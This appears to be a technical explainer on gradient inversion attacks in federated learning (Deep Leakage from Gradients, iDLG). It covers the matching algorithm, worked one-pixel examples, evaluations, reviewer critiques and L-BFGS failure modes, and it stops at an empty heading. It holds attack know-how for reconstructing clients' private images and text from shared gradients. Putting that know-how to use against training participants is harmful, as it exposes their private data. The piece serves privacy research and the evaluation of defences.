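# Reconstructing training images from shared gradients: Deep Leakage from Gradients, iDLG and the limit on batch size

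## What a federated learning client sends, and who can read it

Gradient inversion reconstructs private training data from the gradients a participant shares while helping to train a machine-learning model. It matters most for federated learning, in which many data owners, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together. Each owner, called a client, keeps its photographs or records and sends out only numerical corrections to the model.

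*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that the gradient a client sends can be enough to reconstruct the image it trained on. The method, DLG, starts from random noise and adjusts it until it yields the same gradient as the client's image. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) added a formula for computing the image's label directly from the gradient, which leaves only the image to search for. DLG worked on batches of up to eight images, and iDLG on one image at a time. The reason for these limits, and whether a real client can rely on them for protection, depend on what the client computes and sends.

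### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable weights, written together as W. It takes an image x, which is a list of n pixel values, and returns one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, zᵢ for class i. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The correct answer enters as a one-hot label y, a vector with a 1 in the position of the right class and 0 everywhere else. The cross-entropy loss then measures how wrong the model is:

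ℓ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log pᵢ

Since all but one of the yᵢ are zero, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, has one entry for every weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A training step subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient from the weights, where η is the learning rate. In practice the step usually rests on a batch of B images, and the gradient is the average over them:

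g = (1/B) Σₖ ∇ℓ(xₖ, yₖ; W)

The gradient averaged over a batch contains as many numbers as the gradient of a single image, so an observer trying to reconstruct a batch of 100 images must recover 100 times as many pixels from the same number of values.

### One gradient, or many steps

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and described the two protocols relevant here. In each round of either protocol, the server sends the current weights to a random fraction of the clients, those clients run a computation on their own data and send back the results, and the server combines them.

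In the simpler protocol, FedSGD, each client computes one gradient over all its local examples and sends it to the server. The server averages these gradients, giving more weight to clients with more data, and takes one training step.

In FedAvg, the client does more of the work. A client with m examples splits them into mini-batches of size B, passes over them E times, and updates its own copy of the model after every mini-batch, for a total of E·m/B local steps. With 600 examples, mini-batches of 50 and 20 passes, that is 240 steps. The client then sends its new weights to the server, which averages the clients' models. McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg this way to reduce communication, and it cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

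Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK* that a FedSGD server receives the gradient itself, while a FedAvg server can only subtract the old weights from the new ones. After one local step, the difference is −ηg, so anyone who knows the learning rate η can recover the gradient g. After 240 steps, it is a scaled sum of 240 gradients, nearly all computed at intermediate weights that the client never sent. DLG and iDLG both assume that the attacker has a single gradient.

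That was already not the usual case in the largest deployment of the time. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described Google's production system for Android phones, which had about ten million active devices a day and typically a few hundred in each round. The system's primary algorithm was FedAvg.

### What the observer holds

DLG needs one client's gradient, the model with its current weights, the size of the images, and the number of images in the batch. Du and colleagues class these as basic information that a server in a practical system can easily get. The model and weights are not secret, since every participant needs them to train.

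Zhu and colleagues put the observer in either of two places. One is the central server. The other is among the participants themselves, in systems that have no server and in which neighbours pass gradients to each other directly. Regulators have worried about attacks by participants as well. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, recount a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might let one participant reconstruct private information held by the other, and the project was not extended. (The data there were tables, not images.)

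The standard assumption is that the server is honest but curious. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) allows this server to store and analyse each user's updates separately, but not to change the architecture to suit the attack or send out weights other than those the system has learned. Without those restrictions, reconstruction becomes almost trivial, because a malicious server could place a layer at the front of the network from which it can compute the input directly. Clients may be able to detect such tampering, which is one reason most work on the subject assumes the weaker attacker. *TIGER* (2026), on recovering text, still does so for much the same reason.

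The meaning of "honest-but-curious" varies somewhat between papers. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) applies the term even to a participant who trains on a doctored objective, because the cryptographic definition restricts the messages a party sends, not the values it feeds in. The narrower meaning used by Geiping and colleagues fits DLG and iDLG.

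The client's individual gradient is the easiest to withhold of the four things the observer needs. The secure aggregation protocol withholds it by having devices mask their updates so that the server can read only the sum over a group. Google's system offered this protocol as an option, and Zhu and colleagues list it among the defences against DLG.

The symbols are as follows, with a prime marking the attacker's guess.

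| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | a private image of n pixel values, and its one-hot label |
| W | the model's weights |
| zᵢ, pᵢ | the logit and the softmax probability of class i |
| ℓ | the cross-entropy loss |
| B | batch size: the number of images averaged into one shared gradient |
| g | the shared gradient, averaged over the client's batch |
| η | the learning rate |
| x′, y′ | the dummy image and dummy label |
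| g′ | the dummy gradient, which x′ and y′ produce at the weights W |

Gradient matching adjusts the dummy data until g′ equals g. Closed-form recovery computes the data from g with a formula or by solving equations, without searching from a random start.

### Why gradients looked safe

As late as 2020, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the safety of sharing gradients was "widely believed". McMahan and colleagues had argued for it from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It states that processing data cannot add information, so an update can never contain more information than the data it was computed from, and they expected it to contain much less. They added that the server has no reason to keep an update once it has applied it. Bonawitz and colleagues wrote that the "ephemeral and focused nature" of the updates enhances privacy, and *Applied Federated Learning*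 (2018), on query suggestions in Google's keyboard, repeats both points. Geiping and colleagues also describe a general view that nobody could recover the original data once an update averaged many examples together.

The first two arguments are weaker than they sound. The inequality limits an update to the information in the data, but an update could still contain all of that information. An update can also be much larger than the data. One of the networks that McMahan and colleagues trained on handwritten digits has 1,663,370 weights, while a digit image has 784 pixels, so a gradient computed on one image has more than 2,000 entries for every pixel. The gradient is therefore not a small summary of the image, though its size does not prove that the image can be recovered. As Geiping and colleagues point out, the difficulty also depends on how non-linear and how badly conditioned the map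 from image to gradient is. The deletion argument relies on the server behaving as promised, but a curious server can keep a copy of the update.

The more serious argument for privacy is that averaging gradients makes individual examples harder to recover. McMahan and colleagues relied on this argument but qualified it in a footnote. They warned that the gradient of a simple word-count model reveals exactly which words a user has typed. They thought the sum of many gradients from an image network was a harder target, "though attacks are still possible".

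### Leaks before 2019

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, discuss gradient inversion alongside two attacks that aim to reveal less about the training data. Membership inference is used to infer whether a given record was in the data, and property inference whether the data have some trait. Melis and colleagues had carried out both attacks on shared updates by 2018.

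A text model begins with an embedding matrix, which holds one row of weights per word, and only the rows for words in the batch get a non-zero gradient. The update therefore exposes the batch's vocabulary, though not the order of the words. "Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning" used this to test whether a particular review was in the batch, by checking whether all its words were in the exposed vocabulary. On Yelp reviews of health services, the attack never missed a review that was in the batch. False positives increased with batch size, because a larger vocabulary is more likely to contain every word of a review that wasn't there. The attack's positive answers were correct 92% of the time at a batch size of 32 and 62% at 512.

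For property inference, the attacker needs their own photographs, some with the trait and some without. They compute gradients on both kinds, train a second classifier to tell the gradients apart, and apply it to the victim's updates. While the shared model was learning to recognise gender, this classifier identified batches of people in sunglasses without error, even though sunglasses were almost uncorrelated with gender in the data (−0.025).

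Neither attack produces a picture. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) did produce pictures in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, using a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, here the shared model, accepts as members of a class. A malicious participant could use this to generate a face much like the one on a victim's phone, though Hitaj and colleagues were clear that it was not the victim's photograph. Melis and colleagues added that the output resembles the training data only if all members of the class look alike, as they do when the class is one person or the digit 9. When the class was "female", the same technique generated generic female faces, from which nobody could tell whose pictures the client held.

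Exact recovery was also possible in a narrow case. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, warned that local data could leak to an honest-but-curious server. A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a bias. The gradient of one row of weights equals the input times the gradient of that row's bias, so dividing the first gradient by the second gives the input. Wang, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, objected that this works only for a batch of one. It also requires the fully connected layer to come first, which is rare in image classifiers.

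Wang and colleagues also developed a server-side attack, aimed at a single client. According to Geiping and colleagues, it recovered an image from a four-layer convolutional network by minimising the distance between gradients, then used a generative network to improve the result. DLG advanced on these earlier attacks by recovering the label as well, handling several images at once, and doing without a generative model. Zhu and colleagues go too far in presenting it as the first algorithm to obtain training data from shared gradients.

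### Scoring a reconstruction

The plainest measure of quality is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the original and recovered pixel values. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For pixels between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

Suppose an image has four pixels, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the attacker recovers 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. Two pixels are off by 0.1, so the MSE is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0) / 4 = 0.005 and the PSNR is 23 dB. Each tenfold drop in the MSE adds 10 dB to the PSNR.

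Both measures compare images pixel by pixel, so their scores can differ from how similar the images look to a person. Geiping and colleagues' reconstructions averaged 19.83 dB from an untrained network and 13.95 dB from the same architecture after training, yet the images from the trained network looked better. LPIPS, a perceptual distance, addresses this by passing both images through a pretrained vision network and comparing the internal activations, with a lower score meaning a closer match.

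A mean reconstruction error can hide large differences between images. Zhu and colleagues report a mean MSE below 0.03 for DLG, against more than 0.2 for the earlier generative attack. If every image had an error of 0.03, a typical pixel would be off by about 17% of the brightness range, so the copies would not be exact. But 85 perfect recoveries and 15 failures at 0.2 would also average 0.03, and most of the client's images would then be fully exposed.

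The same ambiguity affects PSNR. Geiping and colleagues reran the DLG type of search on 100 small images, with an untrained network and 16 restarts per image, and measured a mean of 46.25 dB with a standard deviation of 12.66. Nine runs at 50 dB and one at 10 dB would give almost the same figures, a mean of 46 and a deviation of 12. Averaging the squared errors of those ten runs before converting to decibels would lower the score to 20 dB, because the one failure dominates the average. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting the share of 1,000 runs whose error fell below each of a range of thresholds.

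Reconstruction quality can vary just as much within one batch. Geiping and colleagues recovered mostly unrecognisable images from a gradient averaged over 100 images, but the object was still easy to see in a few.

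## Gradient matching: the search that DLG performs

An observer who holds the model can compute the gradient that any image and label would produce. DLG uses this to test guesses. It looks for the dummy image x′ and dummy label y′ whose gradient comes closest to the one the client sent, which Zhu and colleagues write as

(x′\*, y′\*) = arg min over x′, y′ of ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

In Deep Leakage from Gradients, ∇W is the shared gradient g and ∇W′ is the dummy gradient g′. Subtracting one from the other gives one number per weight, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squares of those numbers. The sum is zero if the gradients agree in every entry, and positive otherwise.

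Training changes a network's weights to reduce the loss on fixed data. DLG uses the same kind of optimization to change an image's pixels, keeping the weights as they were when the client used them and reducing the distance between the gradients.

### The algorithm line by line

For a single image, the listing by Zhu and colleagues amounts to this:

1. Draw every pixel of x′ and every entry of y′ at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
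2. Run x′ through the model, compute the loss against y′, and differentiate that loss with respect to the weights. The result is the dummy gradient g′.
3. Compute the distance D = ‖g′ − g‖².
4. Differentiate D with respect to every pixel of x′ and every entry of y′, and move both a step downhill: x′ ← x′ − η ∂D/∂x′ and y′ ← y′ − η ∂D/∂y′.
5. Go back to line 2. After n rounds, return x′ and y′.

The η in line 4 is the attack's own step size, unrelated to the client's learning rate. The attacker needs nothing more from the client after receiving g, so they can run the loop offline for as long as they like and restart from fresh noise if D gets stuck at a high value.

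Line 4 describes plain gradient descent, but in their experiments Zhu and colleagues used L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of D from its recent steps. They kept PyTorch's default settings (a learning rate of 1, a history of 100 steps and a maximum of 20 iterations) and optimized for 1200 iterations on images and 100 on text.

The label needs special treatment because it is discrete. A pixel can move from 0.40 to 0.41, but a label cannot move slightly from "cat" towards "dog", so there is nothing to differentiate. DLG therefore makes y′ a vector of unrestricted numbers, one per class, and puts it through the softmax function before it enters the loss:

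ℓ = −Σᵢ softmax(y′)ᵢ log pᵢ

With three classes, a y′ of (0, 0, 0) gives every class an equal share of the label, while (4, 0, 0) gives 0.965 to the first class and 0.018 to each of the others. The search can move from one to the other in small steps. Softmax never returns exactly 0 or 1, so the search never reaches an exact one-hot label, but the attacker can simply take the class with the largest entry. Zhao and colleagues found that DLG's labels were correct for 89.9% of MNIST digits but only 79.1% of faces in the LFW dataset.

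### Differentiating twice

The derivative in line 4 takes more work than the one in line 2. By the chain rule,

∂D/∂x′ = 2 (∂g′/∂x′)ᵀ (g′ − g)

The last factor is the current mismatch between the gradients. The factor before it describes how each entry of g′ changes when a pixel value changes. Since g′ is itself the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, ∂g′/∂x′ is a second derivative, ∂²ℓ/∂x′∂W. It has one entry for every pair of a weight and a pixel value. For a network with 100,000 weights and a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 pixel values, that is 307 million entries.

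The attacker doesn't have to write this table out, because PyTorch can derive what is needed automatically. Networks compute their gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through each layer. PyTorch can record those operations and then backpropagate through the record. The code that Zhu and colleagues released turns this on with a single option, `create_graph=True`. Geiping and colleagues, whose attack also backpropagates twice, estimate that each step takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary training step on a mini-batch.

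The search requires a twice-differentiable model. Zhu and colleagues call this a mild assumption that most modern networks meet, but they replaced ReLU with sigmoid and removed strides in their own networks to meet it.

ReLU is a very common activation function, the non-linear step between layers. It returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. A hidden unit passes a gradient back to the weights that feed it only if its input is positive. As the search adjusts the pixels, units switch on and off, and entries of g′ jump. The derivative of D on one side of a jump gives no information about the other side. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and has derivatives of every order, so a small change in a pixel always makes a small change in g′.

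Deep Leakage from Gradients probably removes strides because they shrink the layers' outputs. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image, and the stride is how far the filter moves between positions. A stride of 2 in both directions keeps only a quarter of the positions, which leaves a smaller final layer and fewer gradient entries to constrain the reconstructed image. Strides don't affect differentiability, since each output is still a weighted sum of the layer's inputs.

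An honest-but-curious server may not make either change. It has to attack the network that the clients are training, so the 2019 results carry over only to systems that already use a smooth network. Geiping and colleagues argue that the assumptions DLG and related work make about architecture and weights make reconstruction easier and break the rules for an honest-but-curious attacker. Their own attack, which uses a different distance and optimiser, also recovers images from networks that are not smooth. Keeping ReLU therefore makes DLG's search harder but does not remove the information about the image from the gradient.

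### A model with one pixel

The whole search fits into a model small enough to work out by hand. It has one input x, one weight w = 1 and a bias b = 0, and it gives the probability that the label is 1 as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wx + b)))

The client's input is 0.5 and its label is 1, so the loss is −log p. Differentiating with respect to the weight gives −(1 − p)x, which for these values of w and b is

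∂ℓ/∂w = −x / (1 + eˣ)

At x = 0.5 this is −0.189. Suppose for now that the client sends only this number and that the attacker already knows the label.

The attacker might start at x′ = 0. The dummy gradient there is 0, so D is 0.189², or 0.036. The derivative of g′ with respect to x′ is −0.5, so the derivative of D is 2 × 0.189 × (−0.5) = −0.189. With a step size of 1, the guess moves up to 0.189. The next two steps take it to 0.273 and 0.324, and it keeps approaching 0.5 in smaller and smaller steps.

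Starting at x′ = 2 leads to the wrong input. The dummy gradient is −0.238 and the derivative of D is −0.009, so the guess again moves up, this time away from the client's input. It stops at about 2.51. Since 2.51 / (1 + e^2.51) is also 0.189, the distance there is zero, even though the guess is about five times the client's input.

Both inputs fit because the gradient is x times the error, and a larger x shrinks the error by making the model more confident in the right answer. The size of the gradient peaks at 0.278, near x = 1.28, and then falls back towards zero. Small downhill steps lead to 0.5 from any start below 1.28 and to 2.51 from any start above it. A standard normal draw, like the one DLG starts from, exceeds 1.28 about one time in ten.

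The gradient of the bias separates the two candidates. It equals −1 / (1 + eˣ), without the factor x.

| Input | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the client's) | −0.189 | −0.378 |
| 2.51 | −0.189 | −0.075 |

If D includes both gradients, its value at 2.51 rises from zero to 0.091. The false minimum disappears because D now keeps increasing on either side of 0.5, so going downhill leads toward 0.5 from every starting point. The search can still be very slow. At x′ = 10 the slope of D is about 0.0002, so a plain gradient descent step with a step size of 1 hardly moves the guess.

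An unknown label makes the weight gradient even less informative. With a soft label y′ between 0 and 1, the weight gradient is (p − y′)x′, and a curve of input-label pairs gives −0.189, including an input of 1 with a label of 0.92. Adding the bias gradient, p − y′, again leaves a single answer. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives an input of 0.5, and the label must then be 1.

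Matching the gradient therefore doesn't guarantee recovering the input. The attacker can see D but not the error in the image. Zhu and colleagues assume that reducing D also reduces that error, and they plot both falling together, layer by layer, during an attack. The plots are good evidence for those runs but don't prove the assumption in general. A real network has many more gradient entries than pixels, which makes an accidental match on all of them much less likely than in a model with a single weight. Training can make such matches more likely. Geiping and colleagues point out that if a well-trained network has a loss gradient of zero on several different inputs, their gradients can't be used to distinguish them. The one-pixel model comes close to this for large inputs such as 10 and 12, where both of its gradients are smaller than 0.0005.

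Full-sized attacks also depend on the starting point. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning*, ran gradient matching on faces and on CIFAR-100 from different random seeds, and the results ranged from a good copy to a failure. Some runs failed to recover the image even though the correct label had already been read from the gradient. Noise across the whole image was a poor starting point. The attack was faster and more stable when they filled a quarter of the dummy image with noise and repeated that patch across the rest, or when they started from a plain red, green or blue image.

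Wei and colleagues also give a theorem that guarantees convergence if the problem is convex, meaning roughly that the function is shaped like a single bowl. They argue that this generally holds, but it fails even for the one-pixel model. There, D has two minima with a hump between them when the attacker has only the weight gradient, and it flattens out for large inputs even when the attacker has both gradients.

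### The images and sentences recovered in 2019

Zhu and colleagues attacked images from four collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and LFW (faces). They report using ResNet-56, modified as described above. ResNet-56 is a deep convolutional network with shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block. The weights were random, as in all their experiments.

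Deep Leakage from Gradients shows four attacks in progress, one on an image from each dataset, at 0, 10, 50, 100 and 500 iterations. By iteration 500, each reconstruction is almost identical to the original apart from a few stray pixels. Digits on a plain background were the easiest to reconstruct, and faces took longer. On the shallower ResNet-20, a single CIFAR image took 270 iterations, and batches took more.

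Deep Leakage from Gradients compares DLG with an earlier attack that uses a generative network and needs to be given the class. The earlier attack worked only on MNIST. On SVHN it produced a legible 9 that differed from the client's, and on CIFAR it failed. On all four datasets, mean squared error was below 0.03 for DLG and above 0.2 for the earlier attack. Part of this gap comes from the choice of measure, because pixel error measures how closely the output matches a particular photograph, which the earlier attack was not designed to recover.

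The text experiment used BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words, with 15% of the words in each sentence masked. Words are discrete, like labels, so DLG searches for the vectors that the model's embedding matrix assigns to them. The attacker then replaces each recovered vector with the word whose vector in the matrix is closest.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on three sentences from the NeurIPS conference website. The random starting vectors decoded to strings such as "relief dive displaced". After 20 iterations, one sentence contained the words "annual conference" among nonsense, and after 30 it was complete apart from its capital letters. The other two were just as close to the originals by then. Rounding to the nearest word gives text a margin for error that pixels lack, because a vector that is somewhat off still decodes to the right word as long as no other word's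 vector is closer. The model's random weights contained no information about English, so the word order must have come from the gradient. Three sentences are too few to show much about how often the attack succeeds.

### What the reviewers doubted

NeurIPS accepted Zhu and colleagues' paper in 2019 and published the reviews. All three reviewers found the result interesting. One credited it with "major novelty and high significance", and another called the approach elegant because it needs weaker assumptions than earlier attacks.

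The reviewers' most serious objection was about realism. The second reviewer called an attacker who receives one gradient, computed on one small batch, a "contrived setting", because clients in federated learning take many local steps before they send anything. The reviewer added that systems that do exchange a gradient at every step tend to be computing clusters, where the attacker may already have access to the raw data. This objection is fair for one company's data centre, but it is weaker for hospitals that train together because they cannot pool their records, an example Zhu and colleagues use.

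The reviewers also complained about omissions. The third expected the second-order computation to be slow and found no running times. The second asked which CIFAR dataset the submission used, whether the attack matched the gradients of all the weights, how the networks were trained, and how Zhu and colleagues chose the images they displayed. The first wanted a fuller discussion of the need for a twice-differentiable model.

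The published paper settles some of this by specifying CIFAR-100, all trainable parameters and random weights. It also includes a numerical comparison with an earlier attack, as the third reviewer had requested. It reports how many iterations the attack takes, but not how many seconds.

Even the iteration counts are hard to interpret. Deep Leakage from Gradients gives a maximum of 20 iterations and a total of 1,200. The first reviewer asked what "iterations" meant in that sentence, which remains in the published version. In PyTorch, one call to L-BFGS can make up to 20 internal updates. If the 1,200 iterations are calls, an attack on one image could involve up to 24,000 updates, and the 30 iterations that recovered the BERT sentences could involve up to 600.

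The meta-reviewer called the submission by Zhu and colleagues "a borderline case", reasoning that the attack might not be plausible where gradients are batched, but that companies were adopting federated learning because they believed it gave them privacy, and evidence against that belief could affect their decisions. This seems the right reason to have accepted the paper, because a single recovered photograph refutes the claim that gradients are safe in general, however artificial the conditions.

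Geiping and colleagues later used the reviewer's word, "contrived", for such settings, but they argued that attacks that succeed only there give a false sense of security, because readers may conclude that realistic networks are safe.

### The released code and the trouble with ResNets

Zhu and colleagues released their code on 12 December 2019, during the conference. The repository's front page has a short listing that they present as the core of the method. It follows the published algorithm, passing both the dummy image and the dummy label to L-BFGS and calling the optimiser 300 times. As printed, the listing is only a sketch and would stop with an error on its second line, which reads the size of the dummy label before creating it.

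The paper treats the label as unknown, but a separate notebook, which one of its authors posted under the name Lyken17, seems to have fixed it to the true label. A user commented that the code did this, and *CPL attack*, a repository for the "client privacy leakage" attack that Wei and colleagues study, supports the comment. The repository's code appears to be adapted from the DLG notebook and still contains a note to replace the true label with the dummy label "in both code and slides". Anyone who tested DLG with the notebook in that state was testing it on an easier problem, in which only the image is unknown.

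The network that DLG's code attacks in the same repository is much smaller than a ResNet-56. It has four convolutional layers with sigmoid activations, followed by one fully connected layer. To classify faces of 106 people, it uses 93,262 weights, 87% of them in the last layer, while the image has 3,072 values. The first two layers have a stride of 2, although Zhu and colleagues wrote that they had removed strides.

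The code draws all weights and biases uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. This range is unusually wide. For three of the four layers, whose units each have 300 inputs, PyTorch's default would be about ±0.06. The wider range probably helps the attack. A sigmoid's slope is at most a quarter, so with small weights the image's influence would fade from layer to layer, making the gradients of different images more alike.

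A user of Lyken17's notebook who tried to repeat the ResNet results reported that DLG still failed after they replaced ReLU with sigmoid and removed the strides, as the paper instructs. A second user had the same problem, and neither received working code in the thread. Both failures could be due to programming mistakes, but Geiping and colleagues measured a similar failure. Their rerun of the DLG type of search on 100 CIFAR-10 images also covered trained weights and a ResNet, with the labels known in every run. The last column below converts each mean PSNR into the typical pixel error, as a share of the brightness range.

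| Network | Weights | Mean PSNR | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sigmoid network | untrained | 46.25 dB | 0.5% |
| Small sigmoid network | trained | 13.24 dB | 22% |
| ResNet | untrained | 10.29 dB | 31% |
| ResNet | trained | 6.90 dB | 45% |

Colouring every pixel with the average colour of CIFAR-10, which requires no gradient, would score around 12 dB. On average, the search did worse than this on the ResNet. Geiping and colleagues used a ResNet without DLG's modifications, so their test was harder than the one in the 2019 paper. They also note that Zhu and colleagues discuss deeper networks but "provide no tangible results" for them, and credit DLG only with success on a four-layer network.

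The second row is more damaging because it uses the network that suits DLG best. Zhu and colleagues wrote that the attack can happen at any time during training, but they tested it only on random weights. With trained weights, the same search on the same small network scored 33 dB lower.

Some attacks failed even under favourable conditions. Another user of the notebook posted a log in which D fell from 117.4 to 0.0004 over 80 iterations, a nearly perfect match. At iteration 90 it was 213.9, higher than at the random start, and it stayed exactly there until the run ended 200 iterations later. A different user avoided the problem by deleting the line that fixed the random seed, so that each run began from different noise. Lyken17 blamed L-BFGS and was already testing Adam as a more robust optimiser to use instead.

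## L-BFGS: what the optimiser assumes and where it breaks down

The jump from 0.0004 to 213.9 in the user's log looks like the result of one very large step. L-BFGS sets the length of each step from an estimate of curvature, so an estimate close to zero can make the step very long. DLG ran L-BFGS without the usual safeguard against this.

### From Newton's method to stored pairs

Plain gradient descent moves the guess by a fixed multiple of the slope. Newton's method also uses the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. For a single pixel, its update is

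x′ ← x′ − (slope of D) / (curvature of D)

If D were an exact parabola with a lowest point, this update would land on that point in one step.

With n pixel values, the slope becomes a vector, ∇D, and the curvature becomes an n × n matrix called the Hessian, H. Newton's step p solves Hp = −∇D. For a 32×32 colour image, H has 9.4 million entries, and for a 224×224 photograph it has 22.7 billion. Each entry also takes a lot of computation, because ∇D already contains second derivatives of the network's loss and H would need third derivatives.

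Quasi-Newton methods estimate the curvature from steps they have already taken. After each update they record two vectors, the change in the guess and the change in the slope:

s = x′(new) − x′(old)

y = ∇D(new) − ∇D(old)

On a parabola, y equals Hs exactly. These methods therefore require their estimate B of the Hessian to satisfy Bs = y, called the secant condition. For a single pixel, this condition determines the curvature as y/s, but for 3,072 pixel values it determines the curvature only along the last step. The BFGS method, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, fills in the rest by changing its previous estimate as little as possible, but it still has to store an n × n matrix.

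L-BFGS is the limited-memory version, which Liu and Nocedal set out in *On the Limited Memory BFGS Method for Large Scale Optimization* (1989). It keeps only the most recent pairs of s and y. A hundred pairs for a 32×32 colour image come to 614,400 numbers, about 7% of the size of the Hessian. The optimiser works out its next step from these pairs with a procedure called the two-loop recursion, which the source code of PyTorch implements as follows:

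1. Set q = −∇D.
2. Go through the pairs from newest to oldest. For each one, compute a = (s·q)/(y·s), keep that number, and subtract a·y from q.
3. Multiply q by (y·s)/(y·y), using the newest pair, and call the result r. This gives a rough scale to the directions that no stored pair covers.
4. Go back through the pairs from oldest to newest. For each one, compute b = (y·r)/(y·s) and add (a − b)·s to r.

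The final r is the proposed step. With one pixel, only the newest pair affects r, which equals minus the slope times s/y.

The recursion requires y·s to be positive, which means the slope increases along the step, as it does inside a bowl. If y·s is negative, the pair describes a dome, and Newton's formula would move the guess towards the top. PyTorch discards any pair whose y·s is 10⁻¹⁰ or less and continues with the pairs it already has.

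### The missing line search

A quasi-Newton step relies on a quadratic approximation that may be inaccurate, so implementations usually add a line search, which keeps the direction of r but tries different lengths. PyTorch's optional line search accepts a length if it meets the strong Wolfe conditions: D must fall by at least one ten-thousandth of the decrease predicted from the initial slope, and the slope along the direction must shrink to at most 90% of its initial size. The second condition also guarantees that y·s is positive. Each length tried requires another evaluation of D and its gradient.

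Zhu and colleagues kept the default settings of PyTorch's *LBFGS*, which leave the line search off. With a learning rate of 1, the optimiser then takes the whole proposed step, whether or not D goes down. The code limits only the first step, when it has no pairs yet, by capping the total change across all pixels at 1.

Each call to the optimiser makes at most 20 updates and can stop earlier, for example when D has changed by less than 10⁻⁹. Lyken17's notebook prints D once every ten calls, so up to 200 updates could separate the nearly perfect match in the user's log from the value of 213.9 that followed.

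### Two runs with one pixel

The one-pixel model shows both how fast L-BFGS can be and how it can go wrong. As before, the client's input is 0.5, and the attacker knows the label but sees only the weight gradient, so an input of 2.51 also matches that gradient.

Starting from 0, the first update is an ordinary gradient step to 0.189. The slope changes from −0.189 to −0.084, so s is 0.189 and y is 0.105. The second step is therefore 0.084 × 0.189/0.105, or 0.151, almost twice as long as a gradient descent step from the same point.

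| Update | Gradient descent | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.340 |
| 3 | 0.324 | 0.431 |
| 4 | 0.360 | 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.497 |
| 6 | 0.407 | 0.500 |

L-BFGS does badly when the guess starts at 6. The slope there is 0.0043, so moving downhill leads towards the false match at 2.51. But the curvature is −0.0031, because D levels off for large inputs, and Newton's formula would move the guess uphill to 7.38. PyTorch avoids this by discarding the pair, but that leaves nothing in memory, so it takes plain gradient steps. After 20 updates, the guess has only reached 5.91.

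After about 285 updates, the guess passes 3.77, where the curvature turns positive. The first pair that PyTorch accepts comes from a stretch where the slope hardly changes, so its y is close to zero and the proposed step is more than 90 units long. No line search limits the step, so the guess lands below −85 and D rises from about 0.01 to more than 7,000. The next update brings the guess back to about 3.75, and two updates later it jumps again.

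A line search would reject the leap because it increased D. It would also avoid most of the crawl. If it lengthened the first step tenfold at a time, the fourth length it tried would take the guess to 1.71, just past the false match, and it could then close in on 2.51. A line search therefore makes the optimiser more dependable but doesn't ensure that it finds the client's input. A long step can even help by luck, as when Newton's method, started at 3.5, jumps over the false match to 0.07 and continues from there to the client's input.

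In the user's run, L-BFGS probably took a similarly large step but ended at a worse point. Extreme pixel values push sigmoid units onto the flat ends of their curves, where changing a pixel has almost no effect. PyTorch's L-BFGS returns without changing the guess if no entry of ∇D is larger than 10⁻⁷ in magnitude. Every later call would then start from the same guess and stop for the same reason, which would explain why D stayed at exactly 213.8976 for the rest of the run.

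### What restarts can repair

Restarting from fresh noise clears the stored pairs as well as the guess. If each run independently had a one-in-five chance of success, 8 runs would all fail about 17% of the time, and 16 runs about 3% of the time. The attacker keeps the run with the lowest D. This works well when failed runs get stuck at a high D, as the one in the log did, but it can't distinguish between the inputs 0.5 and 2.51, because D is zero at both.

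On large photographs, different starts also lead to different answers that all look plausible. In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. Runs from different seeds recovered the right features but put them in slightly different places, so the team ran eight seeds together and penalised each reconstruction for straying from the group's average. On batches of eight images, a plain average raised the mean PSNR from 12.06 to 12.26 dB and lowered LPIPS from 0.655 to 0.578. Aligning the reconstructions before averaging brought the scores to 12.93 dB and 0.484. The gain in decibels is small, but the differences between runs evidently contained usable information about where things were in the picture.

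### Why ReLU makes it worse

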